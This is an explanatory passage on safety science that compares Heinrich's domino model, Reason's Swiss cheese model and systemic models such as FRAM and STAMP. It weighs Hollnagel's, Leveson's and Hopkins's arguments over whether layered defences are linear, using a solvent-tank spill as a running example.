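# Sequential and systemic accident models, and the objection that layered defences are linear

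## Accident models, safeguards and the Swiss cheese picture

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have proposed many since the 1930s, and the models differ on what an accident fundamentally is. Some treat it as the end of a chain of events, some as a hazard slipping through gaps in several safeguards, and some as a loss of control over how a whole system behaves. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel made this three-way division standard. The differences matter wherever people rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, as they do in nuclear plants, cockpits, operating theatres and, more recently, AI systems.

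Investigators work with some accident model whether or not they have chosen one. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, written for radiotherapy clinics, point out that a model's assumptions shape the procedure an analyst follows and therefore the results. Suppose a radiographer positions a patient wrongly under the beam. An investigator who thinks that accidents begin with careless people will interview the radiographer, and the clinic will retrain her. An investigator who looks for earlier causes will examine the training programme, and may find a gap in it that has also led other staff to outline organs wrongly on scans. Both investigators can have their facts right and still lead the clinic to make different changes.

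The filter can lead investigators to look too little or too hard for causes beyond the immediate error. Hospital teams often use root cause analysis, a family of methods for tracing an incident back to its origins. Wong and Pawlicki report that these teams have fairly often stopped at somebody's error without examining the conditions behind it. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) raised the opposite concern about transport in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, where they argued that the popularity of James Reason's Swiss cheese model had led to a "tenacious and dogmatic search" for causes deep in organisations. They worried that investigators would keep looking for hidden causes when the person at the controls had simply made a mistake. Reason had some sympathy with this view. *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's 2020 history of the model, quotes him conceding as early as 1997 that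 the pendulum "may have swung too far".

### Safeguards in layers

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm. For example, an operator filling a tank with solvent watches the level gauge and stops the pump when the tank is full. If a phone call distracts her, an alarm sounds when the solvent reaches a high level. If nobody answers the alarm, a separate switch shuts off the pump. If the switch sticks, the tank overflows, and a concrete wall around it holds the spill until a crew can clear it. The operator, alarm, switch and wall are all safeguards. A safeguard is called a layer when it is considered as one of several that a hazard must get past. Defence in depth is the design principle of using several layers so that the failure of one does not lead to harm.

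The layers around the tank are of different kinds, which is normal. In *Human error*, a British Medical Journal article for doctors, Reason (2000) sorts layers into engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, ones that rely on people such as pilots and anaesthetists, and ones that depend on procedures. Some systems have hardly any hardware. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The layers are a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a check of the record and the mark in the operating room.

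According to Kjellén and Albrechtsen (2017), in *Accident theory and models*, the layers in the Swiss cheese model were at first modelled on physical barriers, which stand between a source of energy and whatever it could damage. Later writers extended the word "barrier" to almost any measure against accidents. A weakness in a signature is harder for an inspector to find than a crack in a concrete wall, because the weakness may depend on who signed and how rushed they were.

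### Heinrich's dominoes

The best-known chain model comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention*, by the American insurance engineer H. W. Heinrich. The book is usually dated to 1931, when the first edition appeared, and *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, gives that date. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins gives a careful reading of the second edition, from 1941. In his account, Heinrich drew five dominoes standing in a row. The first stands for a worker's ancestry and social surroundings, and the second for the personal faults that come from them. The third is an unsafe act by the worker or a hazard in the machinery or workplace. The fourth is the accident, and the fifth is the injury it causes.

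Heinrich wrote that the events leading to a preventable injury "invariably occur in a fixed and logical order". He compared them to dominoes placed so that "the fall of the first domino precipitates the fall of the entire row". In this model, removing one domino stops the sequence. Heinrich told safety engineers to concentrate on the third domino, which represents the unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and on the immediate reasons for it.

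Most of the dominoes concern the individual worker. The first domino's label includes the word "ancestry", and Heinrich wrote of inherited faults as well as acquired ones. Wong and Pawlicki read this domino generously, as circumstances outside the person's control, such as poor access to education. Hopkins calls Heinrich's underlying view of society archaic, which seems fair.

Hopkins also finds a contradiction in the domino model. Heinrich admitted a few pages after the image of the falling row that "many things may occur to break the chain". A person with faults may never act unsafely, an unsafe act may cause no accident, and an accident may injure nobody. Hopkins concludes that Heinrich's theory does not fit his own picture, and adds that Heinrich hardly returned to the dominoes in the rest of the book. However, Heinrich withdrew only the claim that each step must bring about the next.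 He still held that when an injury does happen, it comes at the end of the same five steps.

### Slices, holes and a path through them

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied everyday errors before he turned to industrial accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze retell his story of an afternoon in the early 1970s when, with a kettle boiling and a cat howling to be fed, he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He began to collect and classify such slips. After the disasters of the 1980s, among them Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, official accident reports began to describe organisations as well as operators, and a classification of individual errors no longer seemed enough.

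Reason separates two kinds of contribution to an accident. The first, active failures, are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. He gives the example of Chernobyl, where operators switched off one safety system after another.

Latent conditions are weaknesses that exist before an accident and do harm only in combination with something else. They result from decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. Reason says they can make errors more likely, through time pressure, understaffing or poor equipment, and can also leave long-lasting weaknesses in the layers themselves, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. He had earlier called them latent errors and latent failures. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer and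 longtime collaborator, persuaded him to change the term, arguing that a decision can create such a weakness without being an error at the time.

Reason had studied medicine for two years, and he compared latent conditions to pathogens already in the body. Larouzee and Le Coze list the hypotheses he drew from this comparison in 1988. The more pathogens a system holds, the more likely an accident becomes. A more complex system has room for more of them, although a simple system with poor defences may be more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. People higher in an organisation can create more of them. The most practically important hypothesis is that analysts can find pathogens before an accident, whereas a particular slip is hard to foresee. Reason therefore wanted safety managers to focus on latent conditions. In his 2000 article, he compares active failures to mosquitoes, which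 keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

In the Swiss cheese picture, each layer of defence is a slice and each weakness in it is a hole. Active failures cause some holes and latent conditions cause others. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach the victim. Reason adds that the holes, unlike those in real cheese, are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location".

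In the solvent tank example, a manager cut the maintenance budget last year, and the alarm has been silent since. A technician disconnected the automatic switch during a repair and forgot to reconnect it. After heavy rain, somebody opened the drain in the concrete wall and left it open. The plant can run for months in this state without a spill because the operator stops the pump every time. Then a phone call distracts the operator, who fails to stop the pump. This lapse is the active failure, and an investigator using the domino model would find it first. Reason's model directs attention to the budget, the repair and the drain, all of which somebody could have put right on any day before the accident.

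### Several drawings under one name

Between 1990 and 2000, Reason published at least half a dozen versions of the Swiss cheese drawing, and they differ in ways that matter to the argument about the model.

The first began on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. Reason recalled that Wreathall "started to draw overlapping planes" and that he himself put in the holes. Wreathall brought the idea of defence in depth from the nuclear industry. When the drawing appeared in 1990, in a book that was also called *Human Error*, its planes stood for the parts of any productive organisation: senior decision-makers, line management, the preconditions for work (trained staff, working equipment), the productive activities themselves, and the defences. Only the last plane stood for safeguards. In most of the planes, the holes let through the effect of a managerial decision on its way down to the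 shop floor. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese later, in the early 1990s.

Reason kept redrawing his accident model. His 1993 version has a separate arrow from managerial decisions straight to the defences, which he added after reading reports on accidents such as Challenger that required no unsafe act at the front line. His 1995 version runs from top to bottom, has double-headed arrows for feedback, and presents the accident as a loss of control over risks. Larouzee and Le Coze found no later publication that used the 1995 version.

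Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents*, contains two drawings, both reproduced by Hopkins. The more elaborate one, which is also on the cover, has a row of failing layers above a triangle. In the triangle, organisational conditions feed workplace conditions, which feed unsafe acts, which weaken the layers. Latent conditions can also weaken the layers directly, bypassing the front-line staff. The simpler drawing keeps only the slices. It labels some holes as due to active failures and others as due to latent conditions, but doesn't show where either comes from. In both drawings, the slices have become safeguards, and the management planes of 1990 have gone or moved into the triangle. Reason's explanation was that the productive and protective parts of a system are often hard to tell apart, since a pilot or a train driver is both.

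The drawing in the British Medical Journal in 2000 is simpler still, with slices, holes, an arrow, and the words "Hazards" and "Losses". Reason was writing for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power. He explains active failures and latent conditions at length in the text, but the drawing does not distinguish them.

This version became famous, but it is not easy to understand on its own. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a survey published in 2005, Thomas Perneger showed health professionals a fuller drawing from 2001 with the labels hidden and asked them what its elements meant. He counted only respondents who had said they were comfortable with the model. As Larouzee and Le Coze summarise the answers, most people correctly took a slice for a protective barrier and a hole for a failure, but only about half read the arrow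 as a path towards an accident, and 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding another barrier, which is the central idea of defence in depth. Hiding the labels made the test hard, but slides and posters often show the picture with little more text than Perneger's respondents had.

Most of the critics are responding to this last, simplified picture. Larouzee and Le Coze write that, to the best of their knowledge, the criticisms concern only the 2000 drawing. That is probably too strong, because Hopkins thinks that Nancy Leveson, the engineer who accuses Reason of reinventing the dominoes, had read his 1997 book, and that its streamlined drawing made it easier to interpret him that way. None of these three defenders is neutral, since Hopkins wrote for a volume in Reason's honour, and Larouzee and Le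 Coze conclude in favour of the model. But anyone can check their point about the drawings, and it affects how to read the whole dispute. An objection to a row of bare slices may not apply to a drawing in which organisational conditions feed every layer, or to the text printed next to the slices.

The Swiss cheese picture leaves two questions open. One is whether it is linear, meaning that it reduces an accident to a single sequence of causes, as Heinrich's dominoes do. The other is whether it assumes that the layers fail independently, so that a case missed by one layer is no more or less likely to be missed by another.

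## Hollnagel's three kinds of accident model

The objection that Reason's Swiss cheese model is linear owes much to Erik Hollnagel, who divided accident models into sequential, epidemiological and systemic ones and classed Reason's as epidemiological. He presented the division in a 2002 conference paper and developed it in his 2004 book, *Barriers and Accident Prevention*. He sorts models by their concept of an accident and by what analysts who accept them will look for and try to change.

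Hollnagel's own contribution to the systemic group is FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variations in work combine. Reviewers usually add STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, in which Leveson treats safety as a control problem.

| | Sequential | Epidemiological | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Simple linear | Complex linear | Non-linear |
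| What an accident is | The last of an ordered series of events | Unsafe acts combining with latent conditions and weak layers | A result of how the whole system behaves, with causes and effects acting on each other |
| What the analyst looks for | The event that started the series | Weak layers, and the decisions that weakened them | Ordinary variations in work that coincided and amplified one another |
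| What prevention consists of | Removing a cause, or blocking the step to the next event | Strengthening layers and correcting latent conditions | Monitoring and damping variation, as well as keeping layers working |
| Usual examples | Heinrich's dominoes | The Swiss cheese model | FRAM, STAMP |

In *Safety III*, a long critique of two of Hollnagel's later books, Leveson (2020) illustrates sequential thinking with a tank explosion. Moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the tank bursts at its operating pressure. The fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break this chain by using a drying agent to keep the moisture out, a stainless steel coating to prevent the corrosion, or a screen around the tank to catch the fragments.

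An investigator works back along such a chain to a root cause, which *Linear and Latent Failure Models* defines as an initial trigger that sets everything else in motion. Leveson objects that the investigator chooses where the chain begins. An investigator could go on to ask how the moisture got past whatever should have kept it out, or ask about the regulator who approved the design. In practice, she writes, investigators stop at something easy to prevent, or at a person because it is hard to name an event that made somebody err.

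The solvent tank overflow needs an epidemiological explanation because no single sequence of events led to it. The weaknesses in the defensive layers had separate origins and caused harm only in combination with the operator's lapse.

A systemic analyst would instead ask how filling the tank normally goes, including on the many days when nothing spilled. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, argue that work mostly goes well because people and organisations adjust what they do to the conditions and resources they have. They often trade thoroughness for efficiency, and their adjustments are always approximate. Suppose the operator always takes calls while the tank fills, because tanker drivers ring to ask when they can unload. Suppose too that technicians usually leave the switch disconnected until the end of a shift, so that a half-finished repair does not keep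 stopping the pump. Both habits keep the plant running and do no harm on most days, but on the day of the spill they coincide.

Hollnagel still saw a use for layered defences. His 2004 book sets out a method for analysing them and recommends combining them with performance monitoring. He objects to a prevention strategy that consists only of removing or containing causes. Accepting his division of accident models into three kinds is not by itself a reason to remove a defence such as an alarm.

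### One line or several

Hollnagel also calls sequential models "simple linear" and epidemiological models "complex linear" or, in later writing, "composite linear". "Linear" here means that influence runs one way, from the causes towards the accident, although critics of layered models also use it in other senses. In a simple linear model, the causes form a single line. In a complex linear model, several lines start at different times and places and meet at the accident.

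Hollnagel classes Reason's Swiss cheese model as complex linear. He accepts that it combines several causes and moves attention from the worker to the organisation. But as Larouzee and Le Coze report his argument, the arrow through the holes still implies that causation runs in a line, and the model still directs prevention towards stronger defences. They also report that Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, worries that people who picture a system as separate parts may work on the quality of each part and never consider the whole.

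The complex linear model omits the effect that one layer can have on another. Suppose the alarm in the tank example works so reliably that the operator stops watching the gauge. If the alarm then fails, an analyst using the model could record the inattentive operator and the failed alarm as two holes that lined up. The model would not show that the alarm's reliability led the operator to stop watching.

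Leveson rejects the label "epidemiological". She points out that a real epidemiological model of accidents existed much earlier. In the 1940s John Gordon, a professor of epidemiology at Harvard, proposed treating accidents as a public health problem. In his model, an injury results from an agent (some form of physical energy), a victim and an environment, and none of the three explains it alone. Researchers in this tradition look for patterns in large sets of injury records without assuming how the factors are related.

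Hollnagel's label "epidemiological" fits Reason's comparison of latent conditions with pathogens in the body. Leveson is right that the name misleads, but renaming the group would not change which models belong to it. Gordon's work is a bigger problem for the idea that the three kinds of model succeeded one another. He expected complex interactions among his three factors, which is close to what Hollnagel requires of a systemic model, and he wrote some forty years before Reason's Swiss cheese model.

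### Fault trees, AcciMaps and the 1995 drawing

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and, below it, the combinations of failures that would produce it. For the solvent tank, the top event is a spill outside the wall. Four failures sit below it, joined by an AND: the operator does not stop the pump, the alarm brings nobody, the switch does not act, and the wall does not hold. The alarm failure splits into an OR, since either the alarm makes no sound or nobody answers it.

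Leveson says that a chain with ANDs and ORs in it is still linear, and she is right by Hollnagel's test of one-way influence. It is less clear whether such a tree is simple linear or complex linear. Like the Swiss cheese model, it has several causes that meet. An analyst can include an alarm that has been silent for a year among them, but the tree usually omits causes such as a manager's decision to cut the budget.

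Some descendants of the domino model include management among the causes but still describe an accident as a fixed sequence rather than a combination of factors. Leveson describes a version that Bird and Loftus published in 1976, in which a lack of control by management permits personal and job-related causes. These lead to substandard practices, then to the accident, and then to the loss.

The boundary between sequential and epidemiological models depends on whether causes combine and, separately, on whether the analyst follows them back into the organisation. The answer to both questions is no for Heinrich's domino model and yes for Reason's, which makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Whether a model counts as systemic depends instead on whether effects act back on their causes.

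The AcciMap is harder to place among the three kinds. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked at the Risø nuclear research centre, developed it with Inge Svedung in the late 1990s. *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a chart with six levels, from government policy and regulators at the top, through company management, to physical processes and equipment at the bottom. The analyst places each contributing decision or event at its level and connects it to what it affected.

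The chart is based on a theory that Rasmussen took from control engineering. Decisions at the higher levels should shape what people do lower down, and information about the state of the plant should travel back up. When this exchange fails, the organisation can lose control of a dangerous process. Rasmussen thought that many people create the conditions for an accident over time through their normal work, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour triggers it.

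That theory is systemic, and Waterson and colleagues treat the AcciMap as a method of systemic analysis. But in a later book that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel listed the AcciMap among "more complicated but still linear" approaches, next to Tripod, a method that Reason helped to develop for Shell. He has some grounds for this, because analysts typically fill the charts with failures that lead towards the accident. An AcciMap of the solvent spill might show the budget decision above the silent alarm and the alarm above the overflow, and it could look like Reason's explanation extended to higher levels. An analyst who followed Rasmussen's theory would add that no report of the silent alarm reached the manager who had cut the budget.

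Reason's 1995 drawing with two-way arrows shows more feedback but has less theory behind it. In it, two paths lead to the accident, one through human error and one through failing layers. Larouzee and Le Coze take the feedback arrows and the talk of lost control as clear signs of a systemic stance. They add that the vertical arrangement represents levels of an organisation, not an order of causes.

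Taken literally, the drawing meets Hollnagel's condition that causes and effects interact. But a double-headed arrow shows only that two things affect each other. To use it, an analyst would have to know what passes in each direction, such as a fault report going up and a repair order coming down, and what happens when one is missing. Without that, an analyst could accept the drawing and still produce a list of weak layers. Reason soon abandoned this version, so it is better evidence of his thinking in 1995 than of how anyone used his model.

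### Whether Swiss cheese is systemic

Larouzee and Le Coze argue that the Swiss cheese model is systemic because it covers the whole organisation, from front-line workers to senior decision-makers. They suggest that Reason's view might count as more systemic than Rasmussen's or Hollnagel's, since it gives a better picture of what senior people contribute. Reason himself wrote of Swiss cheese in 2008, "I still think of it as a systemic model".

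Practitioners have also used "systemic" in this sense, to refer to how far the investigator looks. *EUROCONTROL—Systemic Occurrence Analysis Methodology (SOAM)* describes a method for investigating incidents in air traffic control. The method is based on Reason's model and is meant to broaden an investigation from the failures of operational staff to latent conditions deeper in the organisation.

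Hollnagel calls a model systemic if it treats accidents as dynamic, with causes and effects influencing each other. A model can be systemic in one sense without being systemic in the other. Bird and Loftus's sequence begins with management, so it would be at least partly systemic in Larouzee and Le Coze's sense, although it is a linear domino model. In a pilot-induced oscillation, a pilot corrects the aircraft's movement slightly too late, the correction makes the next swing larger, and the pilot corrects again. Cause and effect influence each other in this loop, but it includes only the pilot and the aircraft, not management.

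The holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model move, so its defenders can fairly say that it is not static. However, the slices-only picture cannot show feedback between layers. It can show a hole growing, but not that the hole grew because the layer next to it was working well.

Larouzee and Le Coze nearly concede this. They write that Reason's pathogens suggest only a loose connection between individual behaviour and the accident, whereas Rasmussen's account of people adapting to one another is more explicit about circular causes. They would rather compare the metaphors behind the models than divide the models into systemic and non-systemic. They think the debate should be put aside in favour of asking how the model influences practice.

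There is a good case that Reason belongs with those who study whole organisations. But that does not answer Hollnagel's objection, which concerns the direction of influence, not the number of people the model includes. The objection matters in practice because a safety team that only looks for holes in its defences may never ask whether those defences are weakening each other.

### Hollnagel and Leveson on each other's models

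Hollnagel and Leveson agree that linear explanations oversimplify accidents, but they disagree about whose model avoids this problem. Leveson also sorts models into three groups: linear chains of failure events, the epidemiological model in Gordon's sense, and STAMP. The table compares her classifications with those in Hollnagel's later books, as she quotes them.

| | Hollnagel | Leveson |
|---|---|---|
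| Heinrich's dominoes | Simple linear | Chain of events |
| Swiss cheese | Composite linear | Chain of events |
| AcciMap | Complicated but still linear | A method, not a model of causation |
| STAMP | Composite linear | Not linear |
| FRAM | An alternative to linear causality | Chain of events |

Hollnagel and Leveson apply different tests, and each one's own approach passes their own test. Hollnagel asks whether an explanation begins with something that malfunctioned. A FRAM explanation need not, because everyday variations can add up to an accident when nothing has broken. Leveson asks whether an explanation is a series of events in which each leads to the next. FRAM fails her test because she makes no distinction between a broken part and a growing variation as the link from one event to the next.

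Neither verdict holds up well against Hollnagel's original definition of a systemic model. STAMP describes safety in terms of controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it, so causes and effects influence each other. In FRAM, variations in different functions can damp or amplify one another, so influence does not run in only one direction. Leveson is right that the outcome can still be written as a sequence, but so can any accident after the fact, including one that came from a faulty control loop. The existence of a sequence therefore cannot distinguish her model from his.

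Leveson writes that she has no experience with FRAM and knows nobody who has used it on a complex system. She has nevertheless continued to disagree with Hollnagel's school. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) contrasts her approach with Safety-II, Hollnagel's programme of studying why work usually goes right, this time with healthcare as the main example.

### Other ways to sort, and whether newer models replace older ones

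Hollnagel's three-way classification is used more widely than Leveson suggests. She says that she has seen the terminology only in his writing and in a few places that cite him. But Dekker uses much the same three kinds in his textbook chapter *What is Your Accident Model?*, and Larouzee and Le Coze find the classification in many literature reviews, including *Models of Causation* (2012), a chapter for Australian safety professionals by Yvonne Toft and colleagues. Other people have classified accident models quite differently.

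In *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, Ragnar Rosness and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF distinguish six perspectives on accidents. One is about energy and the barriers that contain it, and another is Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems. A third comes from studies of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for years with few accidents. The other three concern conflicts between objectives, resilience, and Barry Turner's explanation of disasters as breakdowns in the flow of information.

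These perspectives do not fit neatly into Hollnagel's kinds. Turner's theory is probably epidemiological, since it describes danger building up unnoticed over a long period. Research on high reliability has no obvious place in Hollnagel's scheme because it explains why accidents do not happen. Rosness and colleagues also ask when each perspective applies, which encourages safety managers to use more than one.

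Aalto University's lecture slides (2023) arrange accident models differently, on two scales. One scale is whether accidents are abnormal events that something causes or normal events that a system produces, and the other is whether they happen suddenly or gradually. Heinrich's dominoes would presumably be abnormal and sudden, and Swiss cheese abnormal and gradual, while FRAM would sit at the normal end. An advantage of scales is that a model can move along one without moving along the other, as the AcciMap and the 1995 drawing do.

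Hollnagel also puts the models in historical order. He wrote that the epidemiological model superseded the simple linear one in the 1980s, and *Models of Causation* likewise presents the models as an evolution that starts with simple sequences. He expected models to be replaced because work has changed. He argued that ideas that suited early twentieth-century workplaces are unlikely to suit systems that nobody can break down into parts on paper or fully predict.

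Larouzee and Le Coze reject this ranking. They would instead describe each model's strengths and weaknesses on many dimensions, and they see no reason to assume that a more complex model is more relevant. They also suspect that academic reputations and consulting income encourage researchers to declare older models obsolete. The same suspicion applies to Reason and Wreathall, who, as Larouzee and Le Coze acknowledge, also ran a consultancy.

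The dates do not fit a simple succession either. Gordon's work in the 1940s is one example. Another is a 1968 diagram, reproduced by Waterson and colleagues, in which Rasmussen showed a plant operator and the instruments interacting. It was not yet a model of accidents, and his full account came only in 1997, but the control-theory ideas behind systemic models were in use at Risø two decades before Wreathall drew on the napkin.

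In 2006, Hollnagel, Reason and Jean Paries revisited the Swiss cheese model in a note for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the three conceded that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and that no crucial experiment could reject it. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote Reason making the same point about many other models. If this is right, a newer accident model can only be more useful than an older one, and cannot replace it in the way that a better theory replaces one whose predictions have failed.

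Hollnagel could accept this and still defend part of his claim. If accidents in a modern plant often come from interactions that a chain of events leaves out, then the chain is the wrong model for that plant, regardless of which model was invented first. This position is sensible, but it applies only to particular systems. When a tank bursts because moisture has corroded it, an engineer may still be able to explain the accident with a chain of four events and leave out nothing that matters.

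### Models, methods and the people who use them

Some of these disagreements come from the word "model". Leveson separates three meanings of the word: a general account of how accidents happen, a method of analysis that relies on such an account, and a description of one particular system. She classes STAMP as a general account. Analysts apply it through methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which they use to look for hazards in advance. She therefore objects when Hollnagel calls STAMP an analysis method. Hollnagel describes FRAM as a method without a model. Leveson replies that every method rests on assumptions about how accidents happen, and that the principles he lists for FRAM amount to a model.

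She has the better argument on this point. Hollnagel's definitions of the three kinds concern what an accident is, so they apply most directly to general accounts of accidents. They apply to a method only through the account its users have in mind, and people can use the same method with different accounts in mind. Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMaps, published between 2000 and 2015. Most worked with Rasmussen's theory, but others drew on high-reliability research, Perrow's normal accidents or psychological theories of how people interpret situations. Fifteen of the 26 gave no details of how the analysts had built the chart.

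A method's label is therefore weak evidence of how somebody analysed an accident. A hospital team can use an AcciMap, which is a systemic method, and still produce an epidemiological explanation by listing one failure at each level. Another team can start from Reason's slices and ask what each safeguard has led staff to stop checking, even though the picture doesn't prompt that question.

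## What critics mean by calling layered models linear

Critics and defenders of the Swiss cheese model often misunderstand each other because "linear" has several meanings. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, describe a literature in which critics call the model sequential and oversimplified, while its proponents think it embodies systems theory. Both sides could be right if they mean different things. At least five meanings appear in the dispute, and the example of the solvent tank, with its operator, alarm, automatic switch and wall, shows how much they differ.

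| Meaning of "linear" | Everyday example | What it would mean for the solvent tank |
|---|---|---|
| Events happen in a fixed order | A burglar climbs the fence before he reaches the door | The solvent gets past the operator before it reaches the alarm |
| Each failure causes the next | A burst pipe floods a cellar, and the water shorts the fuse box | The operator's lapse silences the alarm |
| Effects are in proportion to causes | Twice the flour makes twice the dough | A brief lapse causes a small spill |
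| There is no feedback | Rain fills a gutter, and the gutter has no effect on the rain | A near miss has no effect on how closely the operator watches the gauge |
| Anyone can assess the whole part by part | A shopper adds up the prices to get the bill | An inspector who approves the operator, alarm, switch and wall separately has approved the plant |

*Linear and Latent Failure Models* uses "linear" to mean that events happen in a fixed order, ending with the accident. Order by itself implies little about whether one event causes the next. For example, a burglar has to get past the fence before reaching the door, but climbing the fence does not unlock the door.

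Leveson defines linear causality as a relation in which one event causes another and the second has no demonstrable effect on the first, so there is no feedback. She also calls it "sequential causality", which suggests order. Some pages later she writes that "linear" simply means a chain in which each event has a necessary and sufficient relationship with the one before. A relation can meet the first definition without meeting this one. For example, rain fills a gutter without the gutter affecting the rain, but rain is not necessary, since a garden hose could fill it too.

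Leveson is stricter with Hollnagel, and rightly objects that he confuses two meanings of "linear". His label "composite linear" concerns the direction of influence, but elsewhere he writes "nonlinear (disproportionate)", which is the mathematical meaning. A system can be linear in one sense and not the other. Pressing a switch can light a whole stadium, a disproportionate effect that involves no feedback. A heater that responds in exact proportion to the cold in a room is part of a feedback loop.

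Leveson's evidence that other people think linearly is sometimes weak. Safety researchers call the staff who handle a hazard directly the "sharp end" of an organisation, and the managers and designers further away the "blunt end". Leveson takes these terms as a sign of linear thinking, reasoning that only a line has ends. But influence can travel both ways between two ends, as speech does on a telephone line, so the terms don't imply that causes run in only one direction.

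In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson object that most methods of accident analysis are built around events and do not adequately capture non-linear interactions. They propose models of how an organisation's behaviour changes over time. In a feedback loop of this general kind, a plant's managers might cut inspections after years without accidents, then bring them back when an accident follows.

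Dekker (2006) is concerned with part-by-part assessment in *Past the edge of chaos*, a short paper on an airliner crash. He also uses "linear" more loosely. *The Complexity of Failure*, by Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, defines linear thinking as following "a chain of causal reasoning from a premise to a single outcome", and contrasts it with seeing an outcome as the product of a whole network of causes. This definition describes how investigators reason more than it describes any diagram. The paper cites Reason's 1997 book among the works that tried to get away from single-factor explanations, so Reason is not obviously a linear thinker by this definition.

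### The objection in six steps

None of the critics sets out the whole objection in order, but a reader can assemble it from Hollnagel, Leveson and Dekker:

1. The Swiss cheese picture shows a hazard following a path through a row of layers.
2. An accident in this picture is therefore a linear chain, like a falling row of dominoes.
3. The picture also shows the layers as separate parts, each with its own holes.
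4. People who work with the picture look for holes and close them, one layer at a time.
5. Some accidents arise from interaction, even between parts that all work as intended.
6. Work guided by the picture therefore misses those accidents.

The conclusion depends on steps 3, 4 and 5. It would follow without the comparison with dominoes, although that comparison has caused much of the dispute.

Step 1 is true of the famous drawing from 2000 and of the row of layers in both of Reason's 1997 drawings. However, the more elaborate 1997 drawing shows two kinds of path. A hazard travels through the layers, and weaknesses travel up to the layers from the organisation below. Anyone arguing about "the path" has to say which kind they mean, and this is a problem for the domino charge.

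### Dominoes and slices

Hopkins quotes Leveson's claim in *Engineering a Safer World* that Reason "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. Leveson repeated the criticism in 2020, calling the Swiss cheese model a minor and mostly graphical variation on the models of Heinrich and his successors. In all of these models, she argues, failures occur in order and each is necessary and sufficient for the next, whether they are drawn as boxes, dominoes or holes.

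Hopkins replies that she has confused two kinds of cause. A sufficient cause brings about its effect as long as nothing else changes. In a closely spaced row of dominoes, the fall of the first is a sufficient cause of the fall of the last. A hole in a slice is not sufficient, because the next slice will normally stop the hazard. The failure of a layer is a necessary cause, or "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it. Cook (1998) similarly writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that each small failure is necessary for a catastrophe and that only the combination is sufficient.

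Every accident has countless but-for causes. For example, an injured worker would have been unhurt if she had stayed at home that day. Hopkins would keep only the causes that somebody could control, and he thinks the Swiss cheese model is useful because it picks them out.

Hopkins is right that Heinrich's and Reason's models differ, but necessity and sufficiency do not quite capture how. Each domino's fall is also necessary for the next, which is why Heinrich could recommend removing one. And if sufficiency only requires holding everything else fixed, including the silent alarm, the disconnected switch and the open drain, then the operator's lapse was sufficient for the solvent spill. But her lapse did not silence the alarm. A falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas, as Hopkins also points out, nothing in Reason's model implies that the failure of one layer causes another to fail.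 This is the better of his two arguments, and it is enough to defeat the charge of linearity.

His claim about necessity also holds better for layers than for holes. Suppose the alarm was silent and the control room was empty. Fixing either problem alone would not have prevented the spill, so neither hole was necessary for the accident, although the failure of the alarm layer was.

Leveson's own account of causation supports Hopkins's argument. She follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill, for whom a cause is the full set of conditions that together produce an effect. Combustion, for example, requires a flammable material, a source of ignition and oxygen. An accident in the Swiss cheese model has the same form, because the hazard must pass through a hole in every slice. The row of slices therefore represents an AND, meaning a combination of failures that must all be present. Leveson doubts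 that the picture can represent an AND, although she accepts that several holes in one slice represent an OR.

Hopkins finds and rejects four more claims in Leveson's book: that Reason's model assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors, and overlooks foundations that people may have laid years before an accident. The last claim is plainly wrong, since Reason's latent conditions can lie dormant for years. The disagreement about systemic factors is partly over the word itself. Hopkins counts organisational factors as systemic, while Leveson uses "systemic" for models based on systems theory.

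On human error, Hopkins points out that Reason's elaborate 1997 drawing includes a route that bypasses the front-line staff. Leveson nevertheless says that if an aircraft's wings fell off, the pilot would bear major responsibility under the Swiss cheese model. But Reason lists designers among the people who create latent conditions, so his account clearly covers a badly designed wing.

### Whether the layers can be both dominoes and independent

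Leveson's comparison of the Swiss cheese model to dominoes seems inconsistent with another of her complaints about it. In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010), in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls the model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model", and in the next sentence she notes that "independence of the barriers is assumed".

If layers are independent, the failure of one is no evidence about whether the next will fail. Layers that behaved like a row of dominoes would be as dependent as layers can be, because when one domino falls, the next is practically certain to fall too.

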